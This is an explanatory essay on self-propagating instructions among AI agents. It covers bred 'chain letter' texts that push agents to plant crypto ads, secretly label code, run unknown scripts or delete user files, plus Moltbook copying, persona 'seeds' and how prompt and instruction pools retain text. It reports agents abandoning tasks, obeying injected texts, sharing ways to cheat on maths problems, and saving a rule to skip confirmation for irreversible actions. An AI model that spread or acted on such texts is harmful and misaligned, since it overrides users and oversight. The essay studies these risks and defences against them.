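Papadopoulos and colleagues began with a team of six agents on a shared coding project. Five had ordinary instructions and could edit files, run commands, keep a private memory file and message each other. The sixth could only send messages and had instructions to spread one of four ideas: concern for whales, moral rights for AI systems, the dominance of one country, or the dominance of AI over people.

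It is hard to guess which instructions will spread well, so the researchers used an evolutionary search to find them. A language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote a set of candidate instructions. The researchers scored each one by how widely the other agents adopted its idea, kept the best, and had the model rewrite those, usually for nine generations.

At the end of a run, the program told the five ordinary agents that it was about to wipe their context and gave them one last chance to write in their memory files. Another model then graded each file from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counted as adoption, which for whales required arguments or projects of the agent's own. An agent that only repeated what it had heard got a 1. This makes the grading a strict test of belief but poorly suited to measuring copying, since an agent that copied out twenty chain letters without comment would also get a 1.

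The idea of AI rights caught on with every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't write it down. The idea of AI dominance caught on with DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some agents abandoned their assignment, and in one run with the whale idea, they started writing software to translate whale sounds.

Much of this came from the original sender, which could keep messaging everybody. When it could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass the idea to the rest, adoption was low. The team experiment was therefore more like a mass mailing from one person than a chain letter.

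### From stranger to stranger

For a closer equivalent of a chain letter, the researchers had agents meet in pairs. Each agent had its own computer with an empty memory file and a persona file describing its character and goals. The program running the agent inserted the persona file into its instructions each time it started. OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, works the same way.

The first agent's persona file contained the text meant to spread. This agent and a newcomer each had ten turns to exchange messages and edit their own files. Then the program wiped their contexts. If the newcomer's files now contained the idea and directions to pass it on, the newcomer became a carrier and met other newcomers. Each round had a fixed number of meetings, divided evenly among the carriers.

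The share of meetings in which a carrier passes the text to a newcomer shows whether the text could keep spreading. If half of them succeed, the number of carriers grows as long as each carrier meets more than two newcomers.

When the agents passed on ideas, they often changed them. A text about American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. A text about AI rights stopped mentioning rights and kept only the custom of each agent acknowledging the next. In some chains the idea faded while the share of successful meetings stayed about the same, so the request to pass something on was copied more faithfully than the message.

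Agents changed the ideas partly by rephrasing them and partly by merging them with the advice on being helpful already in their persona files. The texts that lasted best included instructions to copy at least some of their wording exactly, which senders of chain letters had also tried by 1912.

The researchers also bred texts that asked for an action. The four actions were leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency on the computer, secretly labelling code files, running an unknown installation script, and deleting a user's files. These texts asked for exact copying too, and after a small early drop they spread at a fairly steady rate. Much depended on where the carrier had stored the text:

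| Where the carrier had the text | Share of later carriers | Newcomer took it up | Carrier failed to pass it on | Newcomer did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's persona file | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent's persona file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Some other file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

A text in some other file was still on the computer after the wipe, but the agent often missed it or ignored its directions. Sonia John's chain letter was in much the same position during the ten years it was taped to her wall. The average success rate for the two kinds of later carrier, weighted by how common each was, is about 50 per cent.

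### What stopped the spread

Susceptibility to the action texts varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the researchers had used to breed the texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when it was the first agent and had the text in its own persona file, it deleted the text and warned the newcomer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its persona file was empty.

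The most effective defence was one paragraph in the newcomer's persona file. It warned that some ideas try to spread themselves, and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and also pass the request on. None of the four action texts spread among agents with this warning. The researchers then tried to breed texts that could get around it, testing more than 150 on Claude Haiku 4.5 over 15 generations, and none got past the first newcomer. Some of the warned agents got the carrier to remove the text from its own file.

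This defence works well because the texts must contain an open request for copies. When the researchers tried subtler requests, carriers stopped passing the text on. A chain letter has the same weakness, since its request for twenty copies makes it easy to recognise.

Agents with an empty persona file were more susceptible than those with the default one. Agents with a coding task were less susceptible, mainly because carriers continued with leftover work and didn't mention the text. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced the spread considerably.

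Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the threat as real but currently limited, and say that their set-up was artificial. The agents started with little to do and a stranger to talk to, and they could rewrite their own persona files. Most of the tests used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers chose because they were fast and relatively easy to infect.

To make the test more realistic, they built a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. A carrier now had to write a post, and a newcomer had to find it among the others and adopt it. The first newcomer did adopt some of the bred posts. But that agent then wrote its own version, mixed with philosophical themes from the surrounding posts, and no later agent adopted it. The researchers got further only when they used a script to overwrite the persona file, so ordinary software did part of the copying.

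### What agents repeated on Moltbook

The real Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents could post, comment and vote. Its home page soon showed counts of more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Within days, agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity.

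*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users involved in the interactions. Humans were not supposed to take part, but every agent had an owner who could tell it what to post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security company Wiz traced 1.5 million claimed agents to about 17,000 human accounts. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

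Much of the content was certainly repetitive. Li cites an earlier analysis in which about a third of all messages duplicated popular templates. Papadopoulos and colleagues discarded half of the 1.4 million posts in their collection because those posts mentioned one digital token that spammers were promoting. Li also found 118 identical posts offering to trade votes.

Agents can repeat a phrase without having copied it from each other. Before Moltbook went offline at the end of January, 17.2 per cent of its content referred to an agent's owner as "my human". Moltbook gave agents a file of suggested topics, one of which was something they had helped their human with that day, so thousands of agents could have picked up the phrase from the file.

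### How much were people steering?

Li used the timing of posts to try to distinguish autonomous agents from those influenced by people. An autonomous agent runs on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a person may prompt it at any time. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Equal gaps give a score of 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours give more than 1. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

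Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence, because Li could classify only four of the six accounts by their timing, and autonomous accounts were rare anyway. Four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847^4 = 0.51).

Li also used the outage as a test. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, every agent needed its owner's help to log in again. The share of anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent, and that of Crustafarian posts from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent. Li concludes that these themes had depended on people, but the novelty may have worn off. Li also gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first, human-run ones in one place and scheduled ones in another.

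The 54.8 per cent is therefore a rough estimate, and it leaves out the 82 per cent of accounts that had posted fewer than five times. An irregular schedule suggests at most that someone prompted the agent, not that a person wrote the post. Still, four accounts wrote about 32 per cent of the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all of them on one day, so the mass copying plainly didn't happen because many agents each found a text persuasive.

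The best evidence on self-propagating texts comes from tracking their copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the 700,000 posts up to 18 March that were left after removing the token spam. They used a keyword filter and a language model to pick out about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that seemed intended to spread something. They then looked for other posts with the same links, the same runs of ten words or a similar meaning.

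The clearest example was a chain letter inviting agents to one section of the forum. It asked them to append the whole invitation to all their future posts and to save this rule in memory. Seven accounts, which posted in sync and probably belonged to one person, produced most of the copies. A few other agents obeyed, but they stopped soon after the seven did, so the text had spread at most one step from its source.

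Crustafarianism spread slightly better. One account drove most of the posts, but other accounts kept posting for a while after that one slowed down. The religion had an installation command that overwrote an agent's persona file and memory. Fewer than ten posts by other agents included that command. Some of the interest probably came from people who had seen the religion's website.

A keyword search would miss a phrase that spread without an instruction to copy it. Agents may also come to write alike for other reasons. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted each community's norms. Agents elsewhere have copied text because it was useful. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes agents pooling answers on an obscure German wiki, and others learning from a shared library how to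 cheat on mathematics problems.

### Texts that chatbots wrote and people passed on

In 2025, users helped spread texts written by some chatbots. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people, many of them on Reddit, who believed they had awakened a conscious persona in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT 4o. A persona here is a character that the model keeps up in conversation. There were almost no such cases before January 2025, and the number jumped in April. The personas wrote about similar subjects, especially spirals, recursion and their self-awareness.

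Users and personas wrote what Lopez calls seeds, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made spores, longer records for restoring a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. So a chatbot could help write a seed, its user could post it, and another user could paste it into a chatbot that helped write the next one. One commenter compared this to chain letters, whose copying errors can make later versions better at spreading.

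Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. The guess has little support because Lopez found the cases by searching for people who posted about their personas. As with the petitions, this method misses anyone who never posted.

Other readers asked about the users' motives, since users who believed that the personas were conscious and needed help may have been misguided altruists rather than victims of a parasite. Another commenter thought that the chatbots were mostly amplifying ideas their users already had. Lopez originally wrote that most cases were clearly parasitic, but after a reader asked for data, Lopez changed the post to present this as a personal impression. *Persona Parasitology*, a later reply, points out that the talk of parasites has been mostly descriptive and asks what it predicts.

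The main problem with the comparison to chain letters is that nobody has shown which persona texts descend from which. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. One of Lopez's reasons is that users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found something similar. Their bred texts were full of protocols, persistence and science-fiction language, mainly because models tend to write that way when someone asks for a text that spreads, rather than because selection had favoured these themes. When they asked Kimi K2.5 for new texts, without any breeding, it used much the same themes. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96 per cent of the new texts and 99 per cent of the bred ones. Four of the five other models they asked also used many of the themes. The themes did seem to help harmful ideas spread, since those ideas usually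 did worse after a model had rewritten the texts to remove the themes.

### Has copying improved any of these texts?

Self-propagating texts have spread among AI agents in one experiment. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran each of their four action texts through twenty rounds of twenty meetings each. After each round they erased everything except the persona file, so any change could carry over only through that file.

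All four texts survived to the last round. The texts about labelling code and deleting files produced changed versions, but nearly all the surviving copies were identical to the originals. Copies of the advertising text split into two groups, one close to the original and one very different. Most surviving copies of the installation text had lost part of it. The researchers then tested versions from the last round in fifty new meetings each, and some versions of the advertising and installation texts spread better than the originals.

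The successful versions changed in ways also seen in chain letters. Some credited the text to a particular agent, and others replaced orders with milder suggestions. One had a growing list of the agents that had carried it, much like the list of thirty transfers at the top of the Birmingham letter. The model may have known about such lists from its training. Similarly, people who added postscripts to chain letters had usually seen other letters.

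This meets Lewontin's conditions because the texts varied, newcomers inherited the changes, and versions that won over more newcomers had more descendants. It is less certain how much selection contributed. If about half of the meetings succeeded, each round had only about ten carriers, so a version could become common by luck. The test was also small. With fifty meetings and a true success rate of 50 per cent, chance could easily move the result by 14 percentage points either way. Some of the changes may also have been riders.

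Sorting the cases by origin shows how little of the evidence gets this far:

| Case | Origin of the text | Who or what spread it | Did copying and selection improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in *Thought Virus* | Designed as an attack | Agents | No, it weakened |
| Ideas in the team and in the chains of meetings | Designed by breeding | Agents | Not shown; many ideas faded |
| Forum invitation on Moltbook | Probably a person | Mostly seven linked accounts | No sign of it |
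| Crustafarianism | Probably a person in play | Mostly one account, with some agents and people | Not shown |
| "My human" | Moltbook's own suggestions | Agents reading the same file | No sign of it |
| Shared answers and cheating methods | Models | Agents that found them useful | Not shown |
| Seeds and spores | Models and their users | Users | Possible, but nobody has traced the copies |
| Action texts after twenty rounds | Designed, then changed by agents | Agents | Probably, for two of the four |

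Even the twenty-round experiment began with texts that researchers had bred to spread. Nobody seems to have recorded the case that matters most for instruction pools, in which agents write a text for an ordinary purpose and repeated copying then makes it better at lasting or spreading.

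## How do real instruction pools decide what to keep?

How a pool decides what to keep determines whether a phrase such as "never skip this" can help an instruction last. If an algorithm keeps whatever gets the best test results, the phrase helps only by improving those results. If a person or a model reads the entries and chooses which to keep, the phrase might influence that choice directly. Some pools use one of these methods, and others combine them.

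### Prompts that compete on test scores

An evolutionary prompt search repeatedly rewrites the best versions of a prompt, like the search Papadopoulos and colleagues used to evolve their texts, but it scores each version on tasks with known answers. *EvoPrompt* (2023), an early example, used a language model to write the new versions within a standard evolutionary algorithm. Its prompts beat human-written ones fairly consistently across 31 datasets.

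*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent search of the same name. It starts with one simple prompt and two sets of tasks, one for practice and one for selection. In each round, the program picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of practice tasks. A language model reads the prompt, a record of the run, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and writes a revised prompt. The program then runs the revision on the same batch. If the average score improves, the program adds the revision to the pool and scores it on all the selection tasks. Otherwise, it discards the revision. When the budget runs out, the search returns the prompt with the best average on the selection tasks.

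GEPA does not always revise the prompt with the best average. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these invented scores:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |

The program first finds the best prompts for each task. C ties with A on task 1, but A does better on the other two tasks, so the program rules C out. A then leads on two tasks and B on one, so the program picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. C will have no more descendants, although its average is higher than B's. In tests with a small model, this method raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, because that search tended to get stuck on one idea.

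When an AI system uses several prompts for different steps, GEPA revises one at a time and copies the others unchanged. It can also combine prompts from two lineages, so a system can have two parents, as some chain letters did.

The program that rejects prompts only compares their scores, so a request to be kept doesn't help a prompt pass. However, the model that writes each revision reads the old prompt, and it could carry over a line such as "keep this rule" because it sounds important. The program would not reject the revised prompt because of that line unless the line lowered its score.

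*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a GEPA prompt with some likely riders. The prompt is for AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps for things such as e-mail and payments. The prompt includes advice to put files from March in a folder for Rome and files from April in one for Santorini, which can hardly be useful outside one holiday-photo task. Perhaps the advice raised the score on that task, or perhaps it came along with better advice.

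Irrelevant wording can also affect scores. Agrawal and colleagues ran their search in reverse to find additions that made a model do worse without contradicting the task. They found a prompt with facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems from 76 to 10 per cent. Most of the answers ended with the placeholder from the instructions instead of a number. A reader would probably have thought the trivia harmless, but a search for good prompts would have rejected it.

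Selecting prompts this way takes many runs. By Zhang and colleagues' count, GEPA used 1,026 of its 1,455 runs on AppWorld to score prompts on the selection tasks. This kind of selection also requires tasks with a known score, which most everyday work doesn't have.

### Rewriting the instructions for rewriting

In GEPA, the instruction that tells the model how to revise a prompt stays the same. *Promptbreeder* (2023) lets that instruction evolve too. Its pool stores task prompts together with mutation prompts, which are instructions for rewriting task prompts. A mutation prompt might be "make this instruction more detailed". The model occasionally rewrites the mutation prompt as well, perhaps into "make this instruction more detailed and add an example", which changes how it revises later task prompts.

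A mutation prompt never solves a task, so it has no score of its own. It lasts if the task prompts stored with it score well. It is somewhat like a rider, but it also helps write the task prompts it will be stored with, so a mutation prompt that produces good ones should tend to last.

*Promptbreeder* acknowledges that its system invents new ways of making variants but no new ways of evaluating them, so a text in the pool can change how the model rewrites other texts but not the test they have to pass. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) applies a similar idea to longer instructions by evolving the procedures an agent follows when it edits its own context. Depending on the task, the resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

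### A playbook that a model adds to

Repeated rewriting can erase most of a pool. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier system in which a model rewrote all its notes after each AppWorld task. After sixty steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored without notes.

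The ACE system keeps a playbook of separate bullets. Each bullet has an ID number, a short piece of advice, and two counters for how often it has been helpful or harmful. One model attempts a task using the playbook and may list the bullets it used. A second model, the Reflector, reads the attempt and the results, works out what went wrong, and tags the listed bullets as helpful, harmful or neutral. A third, the Curator, reads the playbook and the Reflector's comments and writes new bullets for anything missing. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook without changing the wording of existing bullets.

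On the standard AppWorld tasks, an agent averaged 53.3 per cent across two measures of success without a playbook, 56.9 per cent when ACE rewrote the whole playbook each time, and 70.3 per cent when ACE only added bullets. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the old bullets word for word.

Removal is much less developed. Zhang and colleagues describe a clean-up step that compares the meanings of bullets, merges near-duplicates, and can prune old or unhelpful bullets when the playbook gets too long. But the instructions they print for the Curator allow it only to add bullets. An outside review of the code, also titled *ACE*, found that adding was the Curator's only working operation, although optional software could merge similar bullets. According to a later version of the review, updating, merging and deleting were still mostly planned. When the code ran normally, a bullet could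 stay in the playbook no matter how many times it was tagged as harmful.

ACE seems to tolerate a fair amount of bad text, which is good for its users but may also make a useless bullet hard to notice from the scores. In a test on labelling financial documents, Zhang and colleagues had a Reflector give deliberately harmful advice at regular intervals. When it did so at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7 per cent, below the 70.7 per cent reached without a playbook. But when it did so only at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1 per cent, close to the 78.3 per cent reached with an undisturbed playbook.

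The counters mix evidence with opinion. The Reflector usually sees whether the attempt succeeded, and sometimes the correct answer, but it has to judge which bullets helped. An agent might cite a bullet like "always check the output carefully" on every task, and the Reflector might mark it helpful whenever the task went well. A specific bullet about one app would be cited far less often, even if it helped more each time.

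Other systems let the model edit existing notes. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), one kind of agent keeps a notebook of its conversations with a user. After every session, the same model that relies on the notes receives the whole notebook and the latest conversation, then returns a list of edits, which the program applies in order.

### Instruction files in software projects

Files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md usually have no counters. Version control carries the whole file from one version of the project to the next, so a line stays until a person or an agent changes it.

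Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About a quarter had one or both files, with a median of 818 words. Agents signed 24.5 per cent of the 106,279 changes to these files. They probably helped with more, because many tools leave no signature.

Little of the text seems to travel between projects. Only 3.4 per cent of the projects with instructions shared a paragraph word for word with the files of at least two other owners, and software had inserted some of those paragraphs. One popular web framework, for example, had put a warning in 44 files that its commands might differ from what the model learned in training. Most of the copying here is from one version of a file to the next, whereas chain letters had to move between people to survive.

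The files change often. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 files and more than 10,000 changes. Depending on the coding agent, 59 to 67 per cent of the files had changed more than once. The median gap between changes was about a day for Claude Code and Codex, and nearly three days for GitHub Copilot. Zarzycki found that 81.8 per cent of projects with such files had edited them at least once after creating them. Both studies looked at files that still existed, so we can't tell from them how many files people had given up on and deleted.

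Most changes add text. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for all three agents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also read 100 changes made after the files were created. They found that 66 added new instructions, 32 corrected existing ones, and at most 19 deleted any. This agrees with Chakrabarti's finding that the typical file more than triples its number of instructions.

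The median correction came 54.5 hours after the file's previous change, but the median deletion of a line came after 16.6 hours, and of a whole section after less than one. Perhaps people mostly delete what they have just added, which would help explain why old instructions are so rarely deleted. But the sample contained only a few deletions, and the researchers measured the time since the file's last change, not the age of the deleted text.

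Sometimes a developer knows exactly what an instruction is for and can delete it without worrying. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) looked at 169 changes to ten frequently edited files. In one change, a developer of the logging program rsyslog removed an instruction and explained that the agent should no longer run a particular style checker.

Instruction files usually don't explain what their rules are for. Zarzycki found no reason given for 74 per cent of directives, and only 10.8 per cent of projects cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions. Chakrabarti found reasons for only 0.9 per cent of instructions. The difference is too large to be chance, so the two studies probably counted different things as reasons. Zarzycki also used language models to sort the statements, and their topic labels often differed from a human reader's.

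Results do not help a curator much either. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which such files did not generally make agents more successful but raised their costs by over 20 per cent, while *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites one in which an AGENTS.md file saved time and tokens. If controlled experiments give conflicting results on whether a whole file helps, a developer can hardly tell from a week's work whether one line does. A model may not be a better curator, since *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* also cites evidence that agents struggle to recognise when stored facts are out of date.

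The programs that run agents can grow in the same way. *Agent Skill Evolution* cites another study in which researchers used the same model with 35 successive releases of such programs. Tokens per task rose by over 70 per cent, with no significant gain in the share of problems solved.

The most common rules in instruction files aren't necessarily the ones people value most. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which practitioners considered rules about a program's overall design highly important, but the files mostly contained small rules about workflow and formatting. That could reflect poor selection, though a project may simply need more small rules than large ones.

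Nobody seems to have measured whether people edit these files in response to bad results. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that would come close. The study would classify changes by purpose, such as correcting a fault or adding something new, and then compare the quality of the code agents write after each kind.

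### A store of past attempts

An agent can also keep records of earlier tasks and what it did about them. When a new task arrives, the program finds the records with the most similar tasks and shows them to the agent as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested rules for adding and deleting these records in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*.

The agents tended to imitate these examples, especially when the old task closely resembled the new one. If the program then stored the agent's response, the new record resembled the old one, so records had something like offspring, which also inherited their mistakes. This process is closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions than a playbook that only keeps the same bullets.

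Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for adding records. One stored everything, and another used a language model to judge whether the response was good enough. The strictest compared the response with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human judge.

They also tried two rules for deletion. The first removes a record if the program has looked it up no more than a set number of times since the last check. The second removes a record if tasks that used it went badly. It applies once the program has looked up the record more than n times, and deletes the record if

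(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ) / k ≤ β

Here k is the number of times the program has used the record, each u is the score on one of those tasks, and β is the lowest acceptable average. Suppose n is 5 and β is 0.5. If the program has used a record six times, with two successes and four failures, the average is 0.33, so the program deletes the record.

The results for an agent that answers questions about hospital records show how much these rules matter:

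| Rule for adding | Rule for deleting | Accuracy | Records at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the first 100 | None | 16.9% | 100 |
| Add everything | None | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| Add what a model approves | None | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| Add correct responses | None | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| Add correct responses | Delete if rarely used | 39.0% | 302 |
| Add correct responses | Delete if results are poor | 42.7% | 784 |
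| Add correct responses | Both | 42.9% | 248 |

Keeping every record was worse than adding none, because the agent went on imitating its own mistakes. Using both deletion rules left about a quarter as many records as using neither, and the agent did slightly better. Xiong and colleagues write the combined rule as a product, which would mean that the program deletes a record only if it fails both tests. That should delete fewer records than either rule alone, but the combined rule left the smallest store, so in practice failing one test must have been enough.

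Deleting records with poor results worked well only with a reliable judge. For an agent that identifies attacks on networked devices, it raised accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when the program checked results against the correct answers. When a language model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent.

Other memory programs use simpler signs to decide when to remove an entry. In Chakrabarti's examples, MemGPT moves entries out when the context overflows, and Mem0 deletes an entry when it detects a contradiction. An extra entry also burdens the agent less in these stores than in an instruction file, because the program shows the agent only the entries that seem relevant.

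### Where can wording decide?

| Pool | What gets copied | Who copies it | Who deletes it | Does the deleter read the wording? | What guides the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search (GEPA) | A whole prompt | A model writes the revision, and the program copies any other prompts | The search program | No, but the model writing the revision does | Scores on tasks with known answers |
| Playbook (ACE) | A bullet | The program | Optional clean-up software, with a model for merging | Partly, when it looks for similar bullets and merges them | Similarity, length and a model's tags, which draw on task results |
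| Instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | A line, a section or the whole file | Version-control software, and sometimes people, agents or other tools | Developers and agents | Usually, except in some wholesale rewrites | Mostly judgement, seldom a measured result |
| Past attempts (Xiong and colleagues) | A task and the agent's response | The agent, by imitating old responses, and the program, by storing new ones | The program | No, unless a model judges the results | How often the program uses a record, and how well those tasks go |

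Wording has the least independent influence in GEPA and in a store of past attempts with a reliable judge. An agent could end a response with "never delete this record", but that wouldn't affect whether the record is deleted. The wording of the task does affect how often the program looks up a record, but that wording normally comes from the user. Wording can have more influence if a model judges the responses, because a wrong answer that sounds convincing might get into the store and stay there. In GEPA, a useless phrase can persist if the model keeps copying it into revisions, but it can't prevent a prompt with poor scores from being dropped.

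ACE gives wording more influence because a bullet's tags depend partly on whether a model rates the bullet as helpful. But in the code that reviewers examined, tags hardly affect which bullets survive, since nearly all of them do. Tags would matter much more if the program started deleting bullets with bad records.

Wording has the most influence in instruction files, because the curator can read every line, seldom has a score for any of them, and often doesn't know why a line is there. Zarzycki found that 80.9 per cent of projects with instructions marked at least one rule as mandatory, and 52.7 per cent had rules about the instruction files themselves. Those rules could tell agents either to update the file or to leave it alone, so the second figure doesn't measure how many projects had retention clauses. But it does show that many curators deciding what to delete are reading a file that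 includes instructions about how to treat it.

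## Would instruction pools favour clauses that protect themselves?

An instruction pool would favour a retention clause if curators deleted notes with the clause less often than similar notes without it. How far the clause then spread would depend on whether agents copied the notes, whether the copies kept the clause, and whether the clause made the agents' work worse. Nobody seems to have directly measured how curators respond to such clauses, so it helps to start with a small model of the effects their response would have.

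### A model with invented numbers

Suppose a curator reviews a pool of notes at regular intervals. At each review it deletes each plain note with probability 0.10 and each note containing a retention clause with probability 0.05. A plain note then lasts ten reviews on average, and a note with the clause lasts twenty.

If agents only store notes and never copy them, halving the risk of deletion has a limited effect. Say agents write 100 new notes between reviews, five of them with the clause. Notes with the clause level off at 100, when the curator deletes five per review and agents add five. Plain notes level off at 950, when the curator deletes 95 and agents add 95. The clause is then on 100 of 1,050 notes, or about 9.5 per cent, which is just under double its 5 per cent share of new notes, and its share stays there however many reviews follow.

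Copying removes this limit. Suppose agents stop writing notes from scratch and instead copy each note once in ten reviews on average, perhaps into another project's file. A plain note then has a fitness of 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, and a note with the clause has a fitness of 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05. The ratio of notes with the clause to notes without it therefore grows by 5 per cent per review. If 5 per cent of notes have the clause at the start, about half have it after 60 reviews and about 95 per cent after 120.

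How fast the clause spreads depends heavily on how much its wording influences the curator. If the clause lowered the risk of deletion only from 10 to 9 per cent, it would take nearly 300 reviews to reach half the pool.

The clause's advantage also depends on exact copying. If only half the copies keep the clause, its fitness is 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 1.00, the same as that of a plain note. Its share would even fall, from 5 to about 4.3 per cent after 60 reviews, because the copies without it add to the number of plain notes.

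### Separating selection from rewriting

A clause can become more common because curators spare the notes that have it, or because models add it when they rewrite notes. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits any such change into a part due to selection and a part due to changes between parent and offspring. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives its standard form:

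w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For an instruction pool, z is 1 if a note has the clause and 0 if it doesn't. The average, z̄, is the share of notes with the clause, and Δz̄ is the change in that share from one review to the next. A note's fitness, w, counts all of its copies, including those that have lost the clause, and w̄ is the average fitness.

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the clause. It is positive if notes with the clause leave more descendants than other notes, and zero if the clause makes no difference. Δz is the average z of a note's descendants minus the note's own z, so it is negative where copies lose the clause and positive where they gain it. E is the average over all notes. Since the equation multiplies Δz by w, a note with few descendants has little effect on this average, as *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*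 (2011) points out.

Suppose 20 per cent of notes have the clause, and the rates of deletion and copying are the same as before. The covariance is the share with the clause, times the share without it, times the difference in fitness: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.008. This is what happens in one review under different assumptions:

| Curator | Copies | Cov(w, z) | E(w Δz) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
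| Deletes notes with the clause half as often | All exact | +0.008 | 0 | 20.8% |
| Deletes notes with the clause half as often | Half lose the clause | +0.008 | −0.010 | 19.8% |
| Deletes all notes equally often | A tenth of the copies of plain notes gain the clause | 0 | +0.008 | 20.8% |

Anyone who only counted clauses would see the same rise to 20.8 per cent whether curators were sparing them or models were adding them.

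The division into two parts is partly a matter of choice, since fitness appears in both terms. *Natural selection. IV* discusses another version, which Samir Okasha prefers, that puts all the effects of fitness in the first term. When half the copies lose the clause, using that version reduces the loss attributed to rewriting from 0.99 to 0.95 percentage points, which is too small a change to matter here.

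According to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), the equation needs only an ancestor population, a descendant population, the trait value of every member, and a record of which ancestor each descendant came from. The paper also cites Price's view that selection can act on collections of inanimate objects, so even a pool that only stores notes has a selection term. The record of ancestors would be the hardest part to compile, because a merged note has two parents and a new note has none.

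*Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) applies the Price equation to the written rules of online communities, which is close to the analysis an instruction pool would need. It describes the part of the change not due to selection as stochastic. That label would be misleading for agents' notes, because a model that habitually strengthens rules isn't changing them at random.

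Rules can change a lot before any curator sees them. In one case from *The Memory Trap*, a user asked an agent to delete a file added that morning. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that there was no need to ask. The agent then turned this remark about one unimportant file into a general rule by saving a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". If many agents wrote such notes, sweeping rules would become common without any selection.

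### When the clause makes agents worse

A retention clause can keep a note in the pool after the note has stopped being useful. Poor results from using the note limit the clause's spread only if they affect which notes agents keep or copy.

For example, agents might copy only notes that have recently helped them. Notes with the clause are more often out of date, so suppose agents copy them once in twenty reviews instead of once in ten. Their fitness is then 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00, so the reduced copying cancels the gain from the clause.

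The clause can also harm a whole pool. Suppose a company runs two agents with equally large pools. The clause is on 20 per cent of the notes in the first pool and 60 per cent in the second, so 40 per cent overall. After some reviews, the shares have risen to 25 and 65 per cent. But the second agent has more outdated notes and does worse, so when the company replaces both with four new agents, it gives three of them copies of the first pool and one a copy of the second. The overall share has now fallen to (3 × 25 + 65)/4 = 35 per cent, although it rose inside both pools. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* describes a form of the Price equation for such cases, with separate terms for selection between groups and within them.

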